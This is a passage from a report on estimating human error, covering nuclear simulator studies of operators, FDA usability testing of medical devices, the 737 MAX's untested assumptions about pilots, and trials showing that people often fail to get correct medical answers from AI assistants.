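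Teams that broke the work down most finely tended to overlook the most important errors. Boring and colleagues suggest that the detail may have hidden them. They also point out that the exercise had no real error rates to show which team was right, and that it compared single figures without the uncertainty around them, so some estimates may have been closer than they looked.

### Fourteen crews in a Norwegian simulator

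The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* reports the largest comparison of predictions with real crews' performance. Fourteen licensed crews from one plant used a full-scale reactor simulator in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts, who did not know the results, predicted how the crews would perform. The assessors saw the results only after they had reviewed the predictions.

Each crew faced two kinds of accident, each with a basic and a complex version. In one, a tube bursts inside a steam generator and radioactive water leaks into the steam system. The crew has to find the damaged generator and isolate it. Radiation readings normally reveal the leak, but the complex version had none. In the other accident, the steam generators lose their water supply, and the crew has to start an emergency cooling procedure before the generators dry out. In the complex version, the crews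 also saw false water levels for two of the three generators.

| Task | Conditions | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Find and isolate the damaged generator | Basic | 0 of 14 |
| Find and isolate the damaged generator | No radiation readings | 7 of 14 |
| Start emergency cooling before the generators dry out | Basic | 0 of 10 |
| Start emergency cooling before the generators dry out | Two false water levels | 7 of 10 |
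| Start emergency cooling before core damage, having missed the first deadline | Two false water levels | 0 of 7 |

These counts are good evidence about difficult tasks but poor evidence about easy ones. If seven of ten crews fail, the plausible error probabilities differ by at most a factor of two, but if none fail, they range from about 0.0002 to 0.17. Bye says such data provide little information about probabilities much below 0.05 to 0.1, a range that includes most of the values in the HRA handbooks.

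Even after the assessors set aside the highest and lowest prediction for each task, the analysts' remaining predictions differed by about a factor of ten for the loss of water and by a factor of about 100 on average for the burst tube. *SACADA for HRA* (Chang, 2018) puts the full spread at more than a factor of 1,000. No method consistently overestimated or underestimated error rates, so a regulator cannot choose one and assume its estimates will be cautious.

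Taken together, the predictions roughly followed the true order of difficulty, but individual teams often got the order wrong. Several were too optimistic about the hardest tasks, where a mistake matters most. Some assumed that crews finish their thinking once they choose a procedure, but crews keep interpreting and deciding as they follow it. Others foresaw the crews' problems but did not raise their estimated error probabilities to match.

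The last row of the table is a test of dependence. Most teams applied THERP's rules and were too pessimistic, since all seven crews that missed the first deadline met the second. Seven crews are too few to rule out some dependence, but the NRC concluded that every method needs to treat it better. Analysts asked whether the same people were working in the same place, but they should also have asked what new information the crew would receive between the two deadlines.

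### Two teams, one method

Nearly every team in Halden used a different method, so the results could not separate the methods' faults from the analysts' choices. A second study, at an American plant, had at least two teams apply each of four methods. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) reports its results for four crews and nine teams of analysts. All four crews failed the hardest task, and three of the four failed the next hardest. No crew failed the other two tasks, though only three crews completed the easiest.

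Teams using the same method mostly produced estimates within about a factor of ten of each other, though SPAR-H seemed less consistent than the other three methods. Most teams ranked the tasks correctly, except that some mixed up the two hardest, but many underestimated the task that every crew failed. All the teams recognised the easiest task but gave it very different failure probabilities, apparently because they had no shared idea of how often crews fail in good conditions.

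This result was better than Halden's, and there are several possible reasons. The analysts could visit the plant, interview trainers and watch a crew in training. They may have understood American crews better than European ones, and some had learned from taking part in the earlier study. But teams formed different impressions from interviewing the same trainers.

The agreement was also partly superficial. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) found that teams with similar estimates sometimes had different reasons for them. For instance, two teams could both estimate an error probability of 0.1, one because it expected the crew to misunderstand the accident and the other because it expected a slip at the controls. The first team would recommend clearer displays and the second better-labelled switches, and at least one of these remedies would not address the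 problem.

### Does an error have a probability at all?

Some critics think better data would not solve the problem. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist who devised his own HRA method, argues that people, unlike components that work until they fail, constantly adjust what they do to the time, tools and information they have. The same adjustments usually succeed and occasionally end badly, so failure has no separate mechanism with its own rate. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker adds that "error" is a label observers attach once they know how things turned out. On this view, an error count reflects the observers' judgement as much as the behaviour of the people they watched.

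Milder versions of the criticism are common among people who use HRA. Bell and Holroyd, who reviewed the methods for Britain's HSE, note that critics often fault the older ones for neglecting context, the organisation, and wrong actions as opposed to omissions. Newer methods try to include these, but as of 2009 nobody had validated those methods against real performance.

The Halden results partly support the critics. Three crews started emergency cooling in time despite the false water levels and so count as successes, but only one had worked out that the readings were wrong. The other two acted because the pressure in the reactor had risen, which is a separate reason to start under the procedure. One of those two crews had caused the rise by misunderstanding an earlier step.

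The number of failures can also depend on how strictly the observer defines failure. In another task, the crews had to bring the reactor's pressure below that of the damaged steam generator. Seven of the 14 crews stopped too early, but only three of those were off by more than 2 bar. An observer who takes the procedure literally gets a failure rate of 0.5, while one who allows an error of up to 2 bar gets 0.21.

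Causes were just as hard to identify. Bye recalls that the researchers had expected to easily tell whether a failure came from a poor procedure, lack of time or a bad display. But usually several factors were present and affected one another. For example, a crew with better training might have coped with the poor procedure.

The probabilities are still meaningful. The same 14 crews went from no failures to seven when the radiation readings disappeared, a difference far too large to be explained by labelling. Context matters as much as Hollnagel says, but a human error probability already refers to a task in defined conditions. His objection applies most to a general rate for "diagnosis" or "reading a display", and least to a rate measured in the situation where an analyst wants to use it.

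Practitioners reply that a rough estimate may be enough, because they need to know which of 20 tasks to fix first and rarely need to know whether an operator will fail three or five times in 1,000. Embrey (1992) thought the emphasis on absolute probabilities was "misplaced" in many ways.

Ranking tasks by risk works if an analyst's errors are consistent. Someone who overestimates the risk of every task by a factor of ten still puts the tasks in the right order. If the errors are haphazard, a task that looks five times as risky as another may be the safer one. The evidence is mixed. Kirwan's correlations and the American rankings support the practitioners' view, but many of the Halden rankings do not. Ranking also does not help a regulator decide whether the total risk is below a fixed limit, because that depends on the absolute figures.

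### From control rooms to everyone else

The people in these collections are mostly licensed professionals who train regularly, work in crews and follow written procedures, and a supervisor may catch their mistakes. A user of an AI assistant typically has none of these safeguards. Control-room operators also have no task quite like deciding which of their medicines to mention, so no operator error rate can be used to estimate how often users leave out a drug such as warfarin.

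Multiplying the operators' error rates by a single factor probably wouldn't give realistic rates for untrained users, because the tasks differ too. The simulator studies used rare and deliberately difficult accidents, while many questions to assistants are easy. A failure rate of 0.5 from Halden could be too high for an ordinary user, and SACADA's 0.8% is probably too low for one who has to interpret a long medical answer alone.

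Researchers have seldom tested whether the figures hold outside the nuclear industry. Boring and colleagues describe one attempt in aviation, in which an analyst named Maguire used HEART to predict errors in landing, hovering and transit flight. The estimates came within a factor of ten of rates from US Army accident records, but Maguire first had to adjust those rates because aircrew tend not to report errors that cause no incident. Users of assistants would be even less likely to report their errors, and many would never notice them.

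An experiment by Zimolong is closer to ordinary work. Forty-eight people ran a simulated factory and had to shut machines down for maintenance before they broke. The participants failed at a rate of 0.029. THERP predicted 0.016 or 0.024, depending on the multiplier, and SLIM, which relies on expert judgement, predicted 0.037. These are good estimates of the overall rate for people outside a control room.

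The judges' ranking of the experiment's 12 conditions by difficulty correlated only weakly with the actual ranking (0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement). They expected workload to matter most, but motivation and the amount of information had larger effects. The judges were not experts, which may explain some of this. Some of the "errors" may also have been deliberate, since participants had a reason to keep a machine running a little longer to finish more parts. Users of assistants are similarly tempted to skip checks to save time.

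Even the nuclear industry has not settled who should take part in studies of human error. The NRC needed error data from fully digital control rooms and asked Idaho National Laboratory to revisit earlier studies. The laboratory has been comparing professional operators with student volunteers on a simplified simulator, to find out whether the cheaper student data can supplement HuREX.

Boring and colleagues conclude that analysts should check error rates in each new field before relying on them. This is easier for assistants than it was for reactors, because ordinary users are far easier to recruit than licensed crews. If none of 14 participants makes a particular error, its true rate could still be as high as 19%, whereas if none of 300 does, the rate is probably below 1%.

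## How do usability researchers and makers of medical devices test for user error before release?

Usability researchers watch people try to use a product and note where they go wrong. They mostly want to improve the product, so they rarely recruit enough people to measure a low error rate. The FDA expects makers of medical devices to do this kind of testing before sale if a user's mistake could seriously harm someone. This makes device testing a close model for testing AI assistants with users. But the FDA deliberately avoids the error probabilities that human reliability analysis (HRA) depends on.

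### Finding problems and showing safety

A formative test is meant to find problems while designers can still change the product. A summative test at the end has to provide evidence that people can use the finished product safely. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines both in *Medical devices* (2015), a standard usually known as IEC 62366-1.

In a formative test, a few people may try a rough mock-up and think aloud as they go. The FDA does not allow thinking aloud in the summative test, which it calls "human factors validation", because nobody uses a device that way at home. It also excludes the manufacturer's employees in nearly all cases. Participants may have the manual, but testers must not tell them to read it. If real users would get training, participants get the same training and then a break of an hour to several days, so that they have time to forget some of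 it.

A formative test of an AI assistant might show that people on warfarin overlook a warning at the end of an answer. The developer would then move the warning to the top and run a summative test with new participants to see whether they notice it.

### How often people complete a task

The basic measure in usability research is the completion rate, the share of participants who finish an assigned task. MeasuringU, a usability research firm, collected rates for 1,189 tasks from 115 tests of business software, consumer software and websites, with 3,472 users. Half the tasks had a completion rate above 78%. The rate was above 92% for the best quarter of tasks and below 49% for the worst quarter.

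A failure rate of 22% is much higher than the one error in 100 to 1,000 attempts that Kelly and Boring give for ordinary human performance, partly because it covers whole tasks instead of single steps.

Failing to complete a task is also different from coming to harm. Someone who cannot find a shop's refund page gives up and loses a little money. The man with the sore knee is in danger even though he completes his task by getting the name of a painkiller.

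MeasuringU suspects that its figures make the products look easier to use than they are. Many of the products were already on sale, so their makers had probably fixed the worst problems. People also try harder when someone is watching, and they assume that any task they are given must be possible.

### How many people a test needs

If a problem affects a share p of users, a randomly chosen participant has a probability of 1 − p of not running into it. The probability that all n participants miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one of them encounters it is:

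1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 15 participants and a problem that affects 10% of users, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%.

| Share of users affected | 5 participants | 15 participants | 300 participants | 3,000 participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 95% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 26% | 95% |

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants. It bases this number on a 2003 experiment in which Faulkner tested a piece of software on 60 people and checked how many of the known problems smaller samples would have found. Samples of five found 86% on average, but the worst found only 55%. Samples of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%. Doubling the sample to 30 raised the average by two percentage points.

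These percentages cover only the problems Faulkner knew about. A problem that affects one user in 100 has a 55% chance of affecting none of the 60 participants, and it would then not be counted as missed. Fifteen participants are therefore enough to find most common problems but will miss most rare ones.

The FDA also warns that the formula's assumptions don't hold in practice, chiefly because people differ in how likely they are to run into a problem. Suppose a fifth of users have poor eyesight, and half of them miss a faint warning that everyone else notices. Then 10% of all users miss the warning, and a random sample of 15 has a 79% chance of revealing the problem. That chance is zero if all 15 participants have good eyesight and nearly 100% if all 15 have poor eyesight. The FDA therefore wants at least 15 participants from each group of users whose abilities or tasks differ in ways that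 matter.

A summative test raises a different question, which is how high the error rate could still be if nobody makes the error. The usual answer is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is slightly too cautious for small samples, giving 20% for 15 participants when the exact figure is 18%. To show with 95% confidence that an error occurs less than once in 1,000 attempts, a developer needs about 3,000 error-free attempts. If one participant makes the error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs about 4,700 attempts.

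The attempts also have to come from many different people who could make the error being studied. Having 30 people make 100 attempts each would not be enough, because one person's attempts resemble one another. Similarly, 3,000 consultations about sore knees would show how often warfarin patients fail to mention the drug only if all 3,000 participants took it.

### From a list of users to the cause of every error

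IEC 62366-1 and the FDA's guidance describe much the same process. An amended edition of the standard, *Medical devices* (2020), addressed 22 points that experts had raised but did not fundamentally change the process. For a home blood glucose meter, the process would go roughly as follows.

1. The manufacturer describes the users and the settings. People with diabetes may have damaged eyesight or numb fingers, and they may use the meter in poor light.
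2. It breaks the use of the meter into tasks and lists the errors people could make in each. The FDA divides a reading into seven tasks, from inserting a test strip to deciding what to do about the result. Complaint files and public databases of incidents show what has gone wrong with similar devices.
3. It picks out the critical tasks, meaning those that could cause serious harm if a user does them wrongly or not at all.
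4. It changes the design to prevent the errors and runs formative tests on the changes. IEC requires manufacturers to prefer a design that rules out the error, then a protective measure such as an alarm, and only then a warning or training.
5. It runs the summative test on the final design. Representative users perform every critical task in realistic conditions, while observers record errors and "close calls", in which someone makes an error but recovers in time. Interviewers then ask the participants what happened.
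6. It looks for the cause of every error and close call, and decides whether another change to the design would help.

An assistant's standing notice that it can make mistakes is a warning, the weakest of the remedies in step 4. The FDA gives such measures low priority because people forget their training and may not have the information at hand when they need it.

Manufacturers record the analysis in a table. In July 2026, two members of the FDA's human factors team, Fiala and Maiorana (2026), in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, presented the current version. For the man with the sore knee, one row of it might read:

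| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| User task | Describe the problem to the assistant |
| Possible use error | Leaves out the warfarin |
| Hazardous situation | Receives a recommendation to take ibuprofen |
| Potential harm | Internal bleeding |
| Severity of harm | Serious injury or death |
| Critical task | Yes |
| Risk control | The assistant asks about other medicines before it names a drug |
| Validation method | Simulated consultations with people who take warfarin |

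The table has no column for probability.

The FDA illustrates the last step of the process with invented test results. Three participants start to flush an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient. In interviews, they explain that the options on the screen confused them. Two participants who made no error say the same, so their interviews also help identify the cause. The designers change the screen, and nobody makes the mistake in a new test.

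In another of the FDA's examples, several people skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger. They have read the warning and know about the risk of infection, but they say "that's just not how I do it." A different design probably wouldn't change their minds, and the meter does more good than harm, so the FDA would accept the remaining risk. But a manufacturer that finds a flaw it could fix may not simply promise to correct it in the next version, or add training without evidence that the training works.

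The FDA revised its guidance in August 2026. According to Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, the revision updated definitions and moved the advice on reports to a separate document, but left the process largely as it was. That document, published in May, lets manufacturers submit less evidence for changes that do not affect users. Fiala and Maiorana give the example of software that detects lesions in the gut. If the manufacturer improves the detection algorithm but does not change the interface, a brief summary is enough.

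Applying this exemption to an AI assistant would be a mistake. Its replies are most of what a user sees, so a new model changes the interface even if the chat window looks the same.

### The case for ranking errors by severity

The FDA distrusts probabilities for user errors, and this shapes the whole process. It describes validation as "primarily a qualitative rather than a quantitative exercise" and sets no numerical pass mark. IEC's companion report to the standard likewise covers choosing scenarios for the summative test by severity, though it allows for other circumstances.

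The probability of a user error is hard to estimate before release. A test in which none of 15 participants makes an error cannot distinguish an error rate of zero from one of 18%. Expert estimates are not much better, as Kirwan's test showed, and a manufacturer who wants to sell a device has a motive to guess low. Nobody can estimate the probability of an error that nobody has thought of. Strochlic and Wiklund, of the safety testing company UL, warn against dismissing an error just because it seems highly unlikely, since the harm it could do matters most.

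Regulators with long experience of user error considered using probabilities and decided against it. This is the strongest precedent against quantifying user error in AI assistants.

The precedent fits a general-purpose assistant less well than it fits a glucose meter. A meter has a handful of critical tasks, and the manufacturer can test them all. People ask assistants about medicines, electrical wiring, debts and chest pain, and a misunderstanding about any of these could cause serious harm. If thousands of tasks are critical, a developer cannot decide which to test first by severity alone.

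The FDA's own process also considers probability at the end. A manufacturer whose device still leads users to make serious errors has to show that it cannot practically make them less likely and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. For the disinfectant wipe, the FDA needs a rough idea of how often an unwiped finger becomes infected to make that judgement, even though it has avoided putting a number on the rate.

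Its objections also apply more to guessed probabilities than to measured ones. A developer that can recruit 3,000 participants to test a common and dangerous task can estimate a useful upper limit on the error rate. It would still need small, closely observed tests to find and explain unexpected errors.

### The 737 MAX and the pilots Boeing assumed

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a severity rating can conceal an untested assumption about users. The aircraft's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

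Boeing had analysed the risk of MCAS activating when it shouldn't. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined that analysis in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and would follow the procedure they had memorised. It therefore rated the hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determined which safety requirements the design had to meet.

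Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but it simulated only the movement of the tail surface that pushes the nose down, not the sensor failure that could cause it. In a real aircraft, the same failure also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. Crews in the air therefore had to deal with several problems at once instead of the single problem tested in the simulator.

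The NTSB compared Boeing's assumptions with what three crews did.

- On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew countered several nose-down movements before the captain cut power to the motor responsible. He switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The aircraft landed safely.
- The next crew used the switches on their control wheels to counter MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes, but they did not fully counter the last few movements.
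- The Ethiopian crew cut the power after the second movement, as the procedure required, but the nose was still too low and they had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight data suggest that they restored the power about half a minute before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

None of these responses matched Boeing's assumptions. Two of the three flights are in the record because they crashed, so the three cannot be used to estimate an error rate, but they do show that trained pilots do not always respond immediately and correctly.

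An NTSB official quoted in Claims Journal (2019) confirmed that regulations permitted Boeing to assume this. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, told manufacturers in its guidance to assume that pilots would act at once to reduce the forces on the controls.

The MCAS case is evidence against ranking by severity when the ranking depends on how people will behave. The rating of a false activation as only "major" depended on the pilots dealing with it, so it implied a probability of pilot error close to zero. The FDA's method avoids this by rating the harm that would result if the user got the task wrong. By that standard, responding to MCAS would have been a critical task, and Boeing would have had to test it under realistic conditions, including the alarms.

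An HRA calculation might not have revealed the danger. In *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, a later analysis of the Ethiopian crash, Jafarli and Al-Douri adjusted general error probabilities for the conditions in the cockpit. High stress and poor attention raised the probability of one type of error in holding the control column from 0.00029 to 0.0008. The crew managed that task, and the calculation gives a higher error probability for trimming the aircraft by hand, which they could not do. But the analysts knew how the flight had ended when they chose which conditions to include, and they did not check the probabilities against pilots' performance in a simulator.

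The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure, on the 737 MAX and on other airliners, and it wanted the FAA to notify foreign regulators of the problem. It also asked the FAA to develop validated methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and then to require those methods. The other two concerned cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and the industry had found no method for evaluating the probability of human error in operating a particular design. By 2019 the NTSB thought that better methods probably existed, but certification still did not require them.

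A small, realistic simulation could have shown Boeing that its assumption about how quickly crews respond was unsafe, even without giving a precise probability. If half of all crews would have responded too slowly with the alarms sounding, a test with five crews would have had a 97% chance of showing at least one crew doing so.

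## How often do people fail to get help from an assistant that knows the answer?

In February 2026, researchers at Oxford University published a large trial of ordinary people using AI assistants to assess medical symptoms. Given a full description of each case, the assistants named a relevant illness 94.9% of the time. People using the same assistants named a relevant illness less than 34.5% of the time. They did worse than people without an assistant, who mostly relied on search engines and their own knowledge.

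*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used a general-purpose chatbot for health information or advice in the past year.

### How the Oxford trial worked

Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and paid them £2.25 each. Participants worked through up to two of ten written scenarios, imagining they were the patient. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to say which health service they needed, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and name every medical condition that had influenced their choice.

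Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right service for each. Four others listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they would normally use at home. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

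The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the assistant users. The assistant users succeeded less than 34.5% of the time, so the control group succeeded no more than about 48% of the time.

The assistants made no measurable difference to which service participants chose. Overall, participants chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

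The gap between the models and their users was also much smaller for this question. The models alone chose the right service 56.3% of the time on average, and their users less than 44.2% of the time. For Llama 3, the difference could have been due to chance. Choosing the right service probably matters more for safety than naming the illness, because someone who calls an ambulance for a bleed on the brain gets the right care even if they think it is meningitis. The drop from 94.9% to 34.5% therefore overstates the practical harm.

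Participants do not seem to have noticed how little the assistants helped. GPT-4o users were about as confident in their choice of service as the control group, and were more willing to recommend AI to friends and family for medical purposes.

### Where the right answer disappears

Bean and colleagues also checked whether the assistant had mentioned a relevant condition at any point in each conversation. This separates getting the right answer from the assistant from using it in the final decision.

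| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Derived: share lost while asking | 31% | 32% | 19% |
| Derived: share lost while reading and deciding | over 47% | over 48% | over 52% |

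Given the whole scenario, GPT-4o would have named a relevant condition in about 95 of every 100 consultations. In conversation with participants, it named one in about 66, which is 29 fewer. Fewer than 35 participants in 100 then named a relevant condition themselves, a further drop of at least 31.

The last two rows of the table come from dividing each reported figure by the one above it. For GPT-4o, 65.7 / 94.7 is 0.69, a loss of 31%, and 34.5 / 65.7 is 0.53, a loss of at least 47%. The second loss is a minimum because the 34.5% is an upper limit covering all three models, and because some participants may have named a relevant condition that the assistant never mentioned.

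An analyst could use 0.31 and 0.47 as rough error probabilities for the two parts of the consultation, but the first also includes cases in which the participant gave enough information and the assistant still got it wrong. The second is closer to pure user error, since the right answer was on the screen, although a confusing reply may have caused the error.

### Leaving out what matters

To find out what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the assistant asked, but the other nine never did. Nine out of 30 is 30%, close to the 31% loss for GPT-4o, but with such a small sample the true share could be from about 15% to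 49%.

One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about the pain but not where it was, how bad it was or how often it came. Sometimes one detail changed the advice. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o recommended emergency care for a possible bleed around the brain. The other left this out, and GPT-4o advised lying down in a dark room.

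The second participant was not necessarily careless, because people without medical training have no reason to know that "suddenly" matters more than the rest of the description, which is why doctors ask about it. GPT-4o's answer was also partly at fault, because a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can be signs of meningitis and arguably called for urgent care even without that word.

The assistant also made mistakes that missing details don't explain. In two conversations, it answered correctly at first but added wrong suggestions when the participant gave more information. In two others, it focused too much on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia".

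An assistant could make up for a poor description by asking questions. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models do this by sending scripted messages to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026. In one script, the patient began with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" and revealed only later that they had diabetes and had skipped their insulin, a potentially fatal combination.

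Each of the three models answered each of the four such cases once. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the first reply gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. Eight of the first replies asked at least three useful questions, but often in the same message as the advice. In one example from ChatGPT, the questions came at the end of a long reply, where a sick person might never reach them. None of the models began by asking the vomiting patient about chronic illnesses or regular medicines, a question that would have revealed the warfarin.

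Hua and colleagues then added a short instruction to ask the most important questions first. The models stopped giving premature advice in all 12 conversations, but still only one of the three asked the vomiting patient about illnesses or medicines, which was the question needed to bring out the decisive fact.

This was a small demonstration without real patients. Some of the opening messages were both misspelled and vague, so the demonstration cannot show whether typing errors alone make the advice worse.

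### Leading questions and self-descriptions

Several of the Oxford participants mainly asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" A question like this prompts the assistant to discuss stress rather than other possible causes.

Ramaswamy and colleagues measured a similar effect in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). In some of the scenarios they gave ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, friends or family played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, playing down the symptoms raised the odds of a changed recommendation about twelvefold, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 3.7 to 36.6.

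The effect might be different in ordinary use. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that Ramaswamy and colleagues made the assistant choose one of four letters and prevented it from asking questions. They gave five newer models exam-style prompts and messages like those a patient might write, and concluded that the exam format caused the poor results. Their argument concerns the overall failure rate more than the influence of friends and family, but an assistant that can ask questions has a better chance of correcting a misleading description.

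What users say about themselves also affects the information they get. For *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi and Aiersilan (2026) asked six models four questions about quitting smoking, posing as 12 different users. Every model mentioned prescription medicines less often to teenagers than to adults, by 32 to 67 percentage points. Caution with teenagers may explain some of that gap, but not why five of the six models gave fewer facts to users who claimed healthcare expertise than to users who claimed none.

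*Curbside Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 41 models and 19 mental health cases. Given the same clinical facts, many models answered clinicians as a colleague would, but gave patients and caregivers simplified advice with more hedging. A benchmark question written in a doctor's language may therefore get a different answer than a patient's own question would.

### Choosing among several suggestions

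The Oxford assistants rarely gave a single clear answer. They mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, which is barely better than picking at random from the assistant's suggestions.

A rough calculation suggests that this explains much of the second loss. Someone who keeps 1.33 of 2.21 suggestions at random has a 60% chance of keeping any particular one. If a GPT-4o conversation that mentioned a relevant condition typically mentioned just one, random choice would have left about 40% of participants with a correct answer (65.7% × 0.60). The actual figure was under 34.5%, so most participants who lost the right answer may have been unable to tell it from the wrong ones.

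The scoring also contributed. The researchers asked participants for every relevant condition but counted an answer as correct if it included one match. A participant could therefore have scored better by copying out everything the assistant mentioned, which would not have shown better understanding.

Errors like these can involve both under-reliance and over-reliance. If a user has a brain haemorrhage and the assistant suggests both that and stress, a user who settles on stress has ignored a correct suggestion and accepted a wrong one.

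*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave participants an assistant's advice without requiring them to ask for it. In Germany, 299 people read a case description and then ChatGPT's reply to the full description. They chose the right level of care 54.8% of the time before seeing the reply and 54.2% afterwards. Another 301 people saw the recommendation of Ada, a symptom-assessment app, and improved from 53.2% to 64.5%. People will evidently change their minds on a machine's advice, at least in some forms.

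ChatGPT may have failed to help because its advice was not much better than people's own judgement, so the failure does not prove that they ignored good advice. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of earlier studies, found that language models chose the right level of care 57.8% to 76.0% of the time and laypeople 47.3% to 62.4%. These ranges overlap, so a model at the lower end has little to add.

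Interviews with 24 other people suggest why some replies are hard to use. Some found the amount of information overwhelming, some complained of generic answers, and some wanted to know how certain the system was. Replies that seemed personal increased interviewees' trust. In the Oxford transcripts, two participants appeared to judge the assistant as they would a person, and one noted that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Two cases are too few to show how common this is, but confidence is a poor guide when only a third of the suggestions are correct.

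### Maths, physics and moral questions

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) found a similar gap in maths, where problems have one right answer, unlike diagnoses, about which doctors disagree. Paid participants used GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b to answer 396 multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, taken from a widely used benchmark. They saw each question, could ask the assistant whatever they liked, and earned ten cents for each correct answer.

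People using GPT-4o did better on maths than people working alone, but significantly worse than GPT-4o by itself. Only 34% of all conversations matched the benchmark assumption that the user passes on the question almost word for word, the model answers, and the user submits that answer.

Chang and colleagues then looked at more than 300 conversations in which a participant using GPT-4o got a question wrong, although GPT-4o had answered it correctly in all 50 solo attempts. In 43% of these conversations GPT-4o never gave a clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. Often the participant had asked a related but different question, or left out a number needed to solve the problem.

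In the other 36% of failures, GPT-4o gave the right answer and the participant still submitted a wrong one. This is clearer evidence of under-reliance than the Oxford trial offers, though some of these participants may have been careless. The split suggests that participants in these subjects had more trouble asking questions than using the answers, whereas GPT-4o's users in the Oxford trial lost at least as many right answers after the assistant had given them as before. A plausible reason is that matching a clear maths answer to one of four options is easier than choosing between three possible illnesses.

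The assistants still did more good than harm. When participants first tried a question alone, they then corrected 54% of their wrong answers with the assistant's help and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

A developer that compared GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b only on the benchmark would greatly overestimate how much more GPT-4o helps users. GPT-4o alone scored an average of 25 percentage points higher than Llama alone, but its users scored only 9 points higher than Llama's users, or 5 points higher if they had tried the question themselves first.

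Outside experiments, it is hard to tell under-reliance from sensible caution. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. About half of the 63 followed the advice, a lower rate than for search engines or health websites. But only about a fifth checked the chatbot's information elsewhere, also a lower rate than for other sources. Nobody knows how much of the advice was right, so the survey cannot show how many of those who ignored it made an error.

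### Have newer models closed the gap?

GPT-4o, one of the 2024 models in the Oxford trial, named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when it had the full scenario. Today's models are far more capable, but better medical knowledge alone could raise that figure by only about five percentage points. Most of the improvement would have to come from models asking better questions and giving clearer answers.

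Choosing the right level of care left more room for improvement, but progress has been uneven. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases. The best scored 74%. Newer models were not more accurate overall, though those trained to reason step by step were better at recognising cases that people could treat at home.

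Two later studies from Google tested assistants designed to draw out missing details. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss their own health questions with two assistants, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version trained to ask for context. Participants found the version trained to ask for context more helpful and more relevant to their situation. In interviews, people said they valued the questions even if these delayed the answer by several turns.

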